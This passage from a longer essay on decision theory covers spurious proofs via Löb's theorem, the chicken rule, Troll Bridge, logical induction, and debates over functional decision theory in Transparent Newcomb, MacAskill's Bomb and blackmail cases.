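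Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a simple version. The payment rule is that the program gets whatever it takes. The program works like this:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search turns up a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
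3. Otherwise, take the $10.

The program can refer to its own code by quining, the trick described earlier. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no proof in which x is greater than y and so to take the $10.

### Löb's theorem and the $5

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can prove P.

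Surprisingly, this means that a consistent system can't prove that all its proofs are reliable, or even that it is consistent. If it could prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

Now let S be the statement "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The program finds it, and since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
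2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of S has a false "if" part. In classical logic, that makes the second half true, whatever it says about the payment.
4. So if there is a proof of S, then S is true.
5. The argument so far uses only the program's code and the payment rule, so the program's own axioms are enough to prove step 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of S.
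7. The program finds this proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no error, and S is true, so the program wouldn't find a mistake by reasoning for longer.

### A conditional that is true for the wrong reason

The program goes wrong at step 3, where it treats "If the program takes the $10, it gets $0" as information about what the $10 is worth. That conditional is true only because the program doesn't take the $10. "If the program takes the $10, it gets $10" is also true, because that is the payment rule. Explosion, which came up earlier as a philosophical objection to FDT, here leads the program to a bad choice, and that choice makes the misleading conditional true.

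People can have equally odd thoughts without coming to harm. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take the $10 and thinks she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her belief makes the $5 look bad, which does no harm because the $5 is the worse option anyway. The program has an absurd belief about the better option, so it never takes that option.

The same argument works in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a functional agent knows her own code, and the predictor runs that code without error. She searches for proofs about her winnings, takes both boxes if she can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes one. Let T be "if my function returns two-boxing, I get $1,000, and if it returns one-boxing, I get nothing". If there is a proof of T, she takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so she gets $1,000 and the first half of T is true. The second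 half is true because she doesn't take one box. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of T, so she gets $1,000 and does no better than Carl, even though she never imagined the prediction differing from her choice.

FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it avoids this, because the agent intervenes on a graph she is given. If the graph is written as equations, as in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), the intervention deletes the equation for her output, so she can't use it to prove that her output is something else. But an agent who had to draw the graph herself would need to reason about her own code and the predictor's. Soares and Fallenstein considered searching for proofs partly because the search doesn't need a graph. If a copy of the agent is hidden in a description of the world, some proof will show where it is and what follows from its output.

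Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the right hypotheticals seem obvious to us because we look at the problem from outside. We can describe the situation with the agent's place left blank, then try different programs there. A program inside the situation is just another part of it, with no blank marked out.

### Changing the search

The program above takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default, so the example may seem rigged. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a program that looks for any proof of what both options lead to and takes the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the payment rule is so simple. But if someone rewrites the rule in an equivalent form that is much harder to work through, the proof that leads it to the $10 gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so the program finds the spurious one first. *An example of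 self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a related danger, in which a program accepts proofs from a malicious source. Checking the proofs doesn't protect the program, because a spurious proof can be valid.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first option it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. In the five-and-ten problem, it takes the $10. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed why spurious proofs don't mislead it. If it could prove that it won't take some option, it could also prove, by explosion, that this option leads to the best outcome. It would then take the option, contradicting the proof. So if its axioms are consistent, there is no option it can prove it won't take.

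However, the algorithm must determine whether a proof of any length exists, which no computer can always do. It also needs to prove what each option leads to, which is seldom possible when chance is involved. And the protection works only when the algorithm evaluates its own options. Suppose it has to find the best option for a program that always outputs "Low", where "High" would pay most and "Medium" less. Since the program provably outputs neither, the algorithm can prove that "Medium" leads to the best outcome, and may recommend it. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program chose "High", and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

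Real programs can't be certain that their hardware will work, but Demski and Garrabrant think this uncertainty often won't solve the problem. A program that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still use the spurious argument when it reasons about the case in which it does. And if it thinks it would take the $10 only if its hardware failed, it may reject the $10 for the same reason as the evidential agent who feared cosmic rays.

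### Taking whatever you prove you won't take

A more direct remedy is the chicken rule, which requires a program to take an option at once if it proves that it won't take it. Suppose a program with this rule had a proof of S. According to S, taking the $10 leads to $0, and according to the payment rule, it leads to $10. Both can be true only if the program doesn't take the $10, so the program could prove that it won't. The chicken rule would then make it take the $10, and S would be false because the program would get $10. Step 1 of the argument above therefore no longer works, so Löb's theorem doesn't provide a proof of S.

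Chris_Leong regards this as a trick that lets an agent act as if she had forgotten what she will do, and he would prefer her to set such knowledge aside openly. In the five-and-ten problem, she could forget everything about herself except that she takes the $5 with some probability p. Her expected winnings are then $10 − $5p, which are highest when p is 0. Every value of p is consistent with what she remembers, so she doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. This works well here because her winnings depend only on which bill she takes.

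### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, presents a problem for the chicken rule and related methods. A program must choose whether to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. If the program crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, an outcome worth −10.

In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the program crosses and its axioms are inconsistent. The program chooses the option for which it can prove the highest value. Let B be the statement "if the program crosses, it gets −10".

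1. Suppose there is a proof of B and the program crosses anyway.
2. It can prove that staying off the bridge is worth 0, so it must also have a proof that crossing is worth 0 or 10.
3. Its axioms therefore assign two different values to crossing. They can also confirm that it crosses, so they are inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the program gets −10.
5. So if there is a proof of B, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of B, and the program doesn't cross.

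Staying off the bridge is reasonable for a program that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that its axioms are consistent. Demski objected to the program's certainty that crossing would have blown up the bridge. A reader replied that this certainty makes sense, because the program would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. Such a proof would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski compared this reasoning to judging a chess move by assuming that you would have to be insane to make it. You might then keep avoiding a good move because it looks insane, even though your avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

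The reader's defence is fair for the first version but not for the second, in which the program weighs probabilities. This program takes any option to which it gives a probability of 0 (a form of the chicken rule), and otherwise takes the option with the highest expected utility. It is certain of anything it can prove. The troll blows up the bridge only if the program crosses because it gave crossing a probability of 0.

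Suppose the program has a proof of B and crosses. Crossing can't have looked like the better option, so the program must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the program can then prove B, so it never crosses, whatever the odds. It would give up a likely gain of 10 even if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit, which is clearly a mistake.

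The chicken rule blocks spurious proofs but leaves a program vulnerable to the troll. Demski considers spurious proofs much the more common problem. He suggests that a full account of hypotheticals about one's own output might avoid both problems, but also that Troll Bridge may just be too hard.

He calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". An evidential agent doesn't smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, and this program doesn't cross because crossing would be a sign of faulty logic. Both treat an action as if it were an observation and infer what else must be true. This is awkward for a functional theorist, whose agent is supposed to smoke. If the agent works out her hypotheticals by proving what follows from her own output, she may reason like an evidential agent.

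According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the argument depends on an "inferential" theory of counterfactuals. Under this theory, an agent who can prove "if X, then Y" must accept that Y would be true if X were. A "subjective" theory drops this requirement, which blocks the argument because a proof of B needn't determine what she expects if she crosses. But a functional agent can't ignore every such proof. She takes one box because her function's output implies something about the predictor's model, so she needs a way to tell which implications to respect.

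### Betting on unproved sentences

Probabilities do seem to help with the related problem of whether an agent will keep its properties over time. Earlier work studied agents that had to prove their actions met some standard, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility instead. But as the second version of Troll Bridge shows, probabilities aren't enough if they just follow what the agent can prove.

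The usual laws of probability assume that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. They would therefore require a program that knows its own code to be certain of its output before computing it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) criticizes the main theories of rational choice on similar grounds. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a partial solution.

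Their algorithm, the logical inductor, works like a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. Traders look for inconsistent prices. For example, if shares in a sentence and its negation together cost much less than $1, a trader can buy both and profit without knowing which is true. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

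Prices that meet this condition have many good properties. If there is no quick way to predict the digits of π, the algorithm learns to give a distant digit about a 10% chance of being a 7. It can also assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities without running into paradoxes. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use because it is far too slow.

A program could use these prices to choose between the $5 and the $10 by looking at bets on what it will get if it takes each one. These bets are conditional, so a bet is called off if the program doesn't take the option in question. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant imagines that the program faces this choice repeatedly and that one trader starts with most of the money. The trader bets heavily enough to make the $10 look worse than the $5, so the program takes the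 $5. The bets about the $5 are accurate and the bets about the $10 are called off, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same next time.

The program gets no evidence about the $10 because it never takes it. As it becomes more certain that it won't, the price of "I will take the $10" falls towards zero, and very little constrains the bets that depend on that sentence.

One reader asked whether the problem arises only because the trader is so rich. Another replied that researchers often study the worst case because logical inductors are hard to analyse exactly, and that problems found this way probably correspond to real ones. A further comment pointed out that the program will take the $10 in this case if the algorithm always gives probability 1 to what it has proved and keeps its other probabilities consistent with that. This works because the payment rule is easy to prove. It wouldn't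 help when a program can't prove what its options lead to, which is when it most needs probabilities.

### Trying every option now and then

Another remedy is to make the program, on rare occasions, choose an option at random. Some of the bets about the $10 then count, the rich trader loses money, and the program learns to take the $10 nearly every time. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the program must not be able to predict when it will choose at random. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Random choices are also dangerous if one of the options is disastrous.

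An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from taking random actions. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might be profitable because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but the interviewer would foresee a settled policy of stealing and reject the applicant.

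Garrabrant gives a similar example in which the program gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor has only the program's information, so it can't foresee the random trials. Whenever the program tries the other bill, the prediction stays the same, and taking the $10 earns more. The program learns to take the $10 and loses the larger reward. A program that learned this way would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because its experiments change its action but not the prediction, which is also what a causal agent imagines.

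Random trials don't solve Troll Bridge either. Demski counts randomness as another dumb reason to cross, so the troll blows up the bridge whenever the program crosses at random. He also describes a program that uses a logical inductor, makes occasional random trials and faces the bridge many times. It may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Demski says it eventually discovers the argument from Löb's theorem and stops crossing, but his post doesn't include the proof.

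## What should a functional agent imagine when she can see that the prediction was wrong?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see into box B, so she can imagine it empty without contradicting anything she sees. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss Transparent Newcomb, Gary Drescher's version in which she can see into both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box on seeing both full, and otherwise left it empty. The agent sees that box B contains the $1,000,000.

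Causal and evidential agents now both take two boxes. They can see the million in box B, so two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, whether they judge an act by its effects or by what it is evidence for. A functional agent takes only box B. When she imagines taking both, she imagines that box B is probably empty, even though she is looking at the money.

### How an observation enters the calculation

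A causal agent who sees that box B is full updates her model, so the box is full in all her hypotheticals. A functional agent uses what she sees only to select the variable she intervenes on. Her model has one variable for what her decision function returns when she sees a full box, and another for what it returns when she sees an empty one. Since she sees a full box, she intervenes on the first.

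The prediction depends on that variable, and the contents of box B depend on the prediction. She sees those contents, and what she sees determines which of the two variables controls her action. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw that box B was empty.

- Suppose her function returns one-boxing for a full box. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent gets $1,000,000. The other 1% of the time, box B is empty and she gets $1,000 with probability q. One-boxing is worth $990,000 + $10q.
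- Suppose it returns two-boxing for a full box. The predictor is wrong 1% of the time, and the agent gets $1,001,000. The other 99% of the time, box B is empty and she gets $1,000 with probability q. Two-boxing is worth $10,010 + $990q.

If she would certainly take both boxes on seeing an empty one, q is 1. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. (The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares print for this case includes the condition that she sees a full box, but their sums leave it out. If they had kept it in, two-boxing would have come out $1,000 ahead.)

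Suppose a functional agent sees that box B is empty. She knows that she would have left the $1,000 behind if box B had been full, so she can tell that the predictor made a mistake. She intervenes on the second variable, and the prediction doesn't depend on it, because the predictor only considered what she would do on seeing two full boxes. Taking box B alone would get her nothing, so she takes both and leaves with $1,000. A functional agent can therefore notice a failed prediction and act on it, and she has trouble only when the prediction was about the choice she is now making.

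Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing here by comparing it to a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so causal and evidential agents would not pay. The driver foresees this and leaves them behind. The lift corresponds to the full box, and keeping the $1,000 corresponds to taking both boxes. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the difference comes from how the stories are told. A critic could reply that the hitchhiker has made a promise to someone who saved her life, which is a reason to pay whether or not anyone predicted it.

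They also argue that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An evidential agent facing Transparent Newcomb would rather not look. If she were blindfolded, she would face the ordinary problem and take one box, which is worth $990,000. If she looked, she would take both, which is worth $11,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, which a functional agent does not need.

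### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill designed a harsher case, called Bomb, for *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the Right box costs her $100. The Left box is free, but she can see a live bomb in it, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would choose, then put a bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right and left it empty otherwise. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times, and left the agent a note explaining that the prediction was Right and the bomb is therefore in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her again.

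Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. MacAskill says that a functional agent takes Left. She reasons that if her function returned Left, it would also have returned Left in the simulation, so the predictor would have put no bomb in that box. By taking Left she proves the prediction wrong, and she dies. But when she imagines taking Left, the box she imagines almost certainly has no bomb in it, just as the box she imagines when she considers two-boxing in Transparent Newcomb almost certainly has no million in it.

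If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the value Yudkowsky and Soares put on survival in their own examples, then taking Left costs her a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar on average, and taking Right costs her almost exactly $100. She would have to value her life at more than $100 trillion trillion for Right to be the better choice.

This reasoning assumes that the simulated agent saw the bomb too. A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that he doesn't specify this. If the simulated agent saw two safe boxes, the prediction was about what the agent does when she sees no bomb. She would take Left in that case, so if she sees a real bomb, she knows the predictor made a mistake. Her choice now is a response to a different observation, so the prediction doesn't depend on it. She pays the $100 and lives, just as she takes both boxes in Transparent Newcomb when she sees that one is empty.

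As in Newcomb's problem, the error rate also has to hold whichever way she decides. If nearly everyone takes Right when they see a bomb, a predictor who always guessed Right would almost always be correct, but a functional agent facing that predictor should take Right.

Even a little doubt about the story is enough to change her choice. Suppose that before looking, she thought there was a probability r that Left would contain a bomb whatever she decided. Taking Left then costs her about r × $1,000,000, and taking Right costs $100. Left is better only if r is below one in 10,000, or lower still if she values her life at more than $1,000,000. Hardly anyone could be that sure of what a dead stranger had done, so a real person who followed FDT would almost certainly take Right. But MacAskill's description rules out such doubts, and a functional agent would take Left if she fully believed it.

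### Blackmail and the rate of error

Mechanical blackmail, a problem described by Soares and Fallenstein in 2015, shows how much a functional agent's choice depends on the predictor's accuracy. A blackmailer has information that would cost the blackmailer and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out, and has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer can't stop the program once it is running, so the blackmailer starts it only after predicting that the agent would pay. The program then sends the agent a letter.

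Causal and evidential agents who get the letter pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, and this makes them safe to blackmail. A functional agent who gets the letter intervenes on the variable that represents her decision function's output when she sees the letter. She expects that the blackmailer would start the program if that output is to pay, and would have left her alone if it is to refuse.

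Suppose that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. An agent who would pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse gets the letter 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, which is $900 on average. So a functional agent refuses. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and she would pay. The two options are equally good at 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011% as the rate at which she pays, but refusing would then cost only $110, so they must mean 0.11%.)

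Among 10,000 people who would refuse, an error rate of 0.09% means that nine get the letter and lose $9 million in total, while 10,000 people who would pay lose $10 million in total. But each of the nine could have saved $999,000 by paying once the letter came. A functional agent who knows that she will refuse also knows, as she reads the letter, that she is one of the nine. She still bases her calculation on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes, and gives no extra weight to the fact that the blackmailer has made one this time.

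She can't imagine away every piece of bad news in this way. In another problem that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, an agent has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor who is never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to ask for $1,000 only if the house is sound and the agent would pay, or if it has termites and she wouldn't. An evidential agent who gets this letter pays, since paying would prove that the house is sound. A functional agent refuses, because in her hypotheticals her decision affects whether the letter comes but not how likely termites are, since they don't depend on what her function returns.

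### Judging the act

MacAskill thinks that Bomb refutes FDT. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what situation she is in and what each option would bring her should take the option with the highest utility. An agent who sees the bomb and reads the note knows that she will burn to death if she takes Left and lose $100 if she takes Right. She has nothing left to predict, so she needs no theory of expected utility. Even if nobody should be completely certain of anything, MacAskill thinks a similar principle would hold for near-certainty.

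Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail. In his version, you can avoid ruin by paying $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again, so refusing won't deter anyone. He calls it insane to refuse on the grounds that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

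Schwarz also disputes the claim that functional agents do better. Among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who follow CDT lose far less, and among people who see a full box in Transparent Newcomb, they get $1,000 more. Functional agents do better only if we also count the letters they never get and the boxes that predictors fill because of how they decide. Schwarz would rather compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them, though he grants that he can't prove this is the better test.

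A functional agent also evaluates refusing in an odd way. In most of the cases she imagines for that option, nobody blackmails her, so she never refuses anything. Schwarz concludes that she can't be asking what would happen if she refused, since any such case would have to include her refusing. He is right, but this supports his advice, mentioned earlier, that functional theorists should speak of their function's output instead of the act.

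One defender answered Schwarz by arguing that the person reading the letter may be only a hypothetical version of the agent, and that her decision determines whether she is real. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. Schwarz's reply is more convincing. The defender's point is easier to accept as the claim that an agent who would refuse will rarely get a letter, but that gives someone holding a letter no reason to doubt that she exists.

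Schwarz takes this further with a case called Procreation. He must decide whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, Schwarz might well never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he should have children, even though he already exists. A defender objected that the case is unfair because a causal agent in the same position also has a father who followed FDT, and so loses nothing by staying childless. The defender proposed a version in which the father uses the same decision procedure as his child. Causal agents would then seldom be born, but that counts against them only if never having been born is a loss to someone, and another reader pointed out that the person deciding already exists.

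### Judging the policy

Defenders of FDT usually reply that Bomb describes one case in a trillion trillion and leaves out the rest. An agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb nearly always finds an empty box and saves $100. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that critics who find such verdicts implausible have misunderstood the kind of problem involved. Some defenders add that if we hold fixed both the bomb and the link between the agent and her simulation, she will almost certainly take Right, so she has little left to decide. But MacAskill gave his predictor a small error rate so that the unlucky case would be possible, and a theory of choice should recommend an action in that case.

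Abram Demski replies that nobody should pose a decision problem without a well-defined procedure for getting agents into it. That procedure fixes how probable each situation is before the agent sees anything, and he judges a policy by its expected utility under those probabilities. By this standard, taking Left is part of the best policy.

MacAskill answered with an example about sandwiches. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado to hummus, but have now tried both and found you prefer hummus. Avocado is the better choice by your earlier probabilities, yet you should obviously order hummus. Demski replied that a policy can take account of what you learn, so even by your earlier probabilities, the best policy is to order whichever you turn out to prefer.

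His answer shows that a functional agent can learn from experience. In most situations, including this one, the best policy is what you would choose after updating on what you have learned. It differs from that choice when what you see depends on what you would do on seeing it. The bomb's presence depends on which box you would take, whereas your taste in sandwiches doesn't depend on what you would order. This argument won't persuade MacAskill and Schwarz, who think that cases you know you aren't in should carry no weight.

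MacAskill suspects that the two sides are evaluating different things. We can use a decision theory to evaluate acts, or to evaluate characters, rules and ways of deciding, and he finds Yudkowsky and Soares unclear about which they mean. He prefers to use causal decision theory for all of these. On this view, it can be rational to become someone who refuses blackmailers, yet irrational to refuse once the blackmail letter has come. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, likewise holds that decision theory is about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are good to have, though a commenter accused him of winning the argument by definition.

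Schwarz thinks an agent may not need a new theory to have a good disposition. A causal agent who is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay, so blackmailers will leave her alone. One defender of FDT compared this to fixing a bad chess program by declaring its opening position a win. The comparison is a little unfair, because people do have pride, and it protects them. But a causal agent who cares only about money still has no reason to refuse.

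Yudkowsky and Soares object to separating the act from the disposition. They expect the right theory of choice to endorse its own use, but causal theorists already grant that their agent may do well to become a one-boxer before the prediction, and some see nothing wrong with this. In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* called the dispute over Bomb an impasse and proposed treating FDT's verdicts as commitments to keep, much like cooperating with your past self. This leaves the recommendations unchanged but takes them out of decision theory. Both sides can then agree that Left is the worse act and argue about whether a commitment that the agent never consciously made is worth dying for.

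### Predictors as players in a game

The academic who proposed pragmatic FDT in 2026 argues that these cases belong to game theory. In ordinary Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees what the agent will actually do. In Transparent Newcomb and Bomb, the predictor must work out what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise, and then decide whether to bring it about. Players in other games do this too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers offer more than a few pennies because they expect people to reject insulting offers.

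On this account, Bomb resembles a ransomware attack. A criminal can lock a company's files and demand $100 to release them. Attacking a company that won't pay wastes effort and attracts the police, so the criminal first predicts whether the company will pay. A company known to refuse is almost never attacked. If the criminal wrongly predicts that such a company will pay, it loses its files, just as the functional agent who takes Left is killed by the bomb. The company loses its files because of its policy of refusing, but the same policy protected it the rest of the time. The only addition to MacAskill's story is a reason for the predictor to leave people alone if they would refuse.

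The comparison makes FDT's verdict seem less bizarre, since people often admire someone who refuses to pay a ransom even when refusing means a great loss. But it doesn't show that the verdict is right. A player in the ultimatum game who cares only about money still gains by accepting a few pennies once the other player has offered them, and game theorists have long argued about whether it is rational to carry out a threat when doing so no longer benefits the person who made it. Real companies also have other reasons to refuse, because other criminals may be watching and the same one may come back. MacAskill removed these reasons from Bomb by making the agent the last person in the universe.
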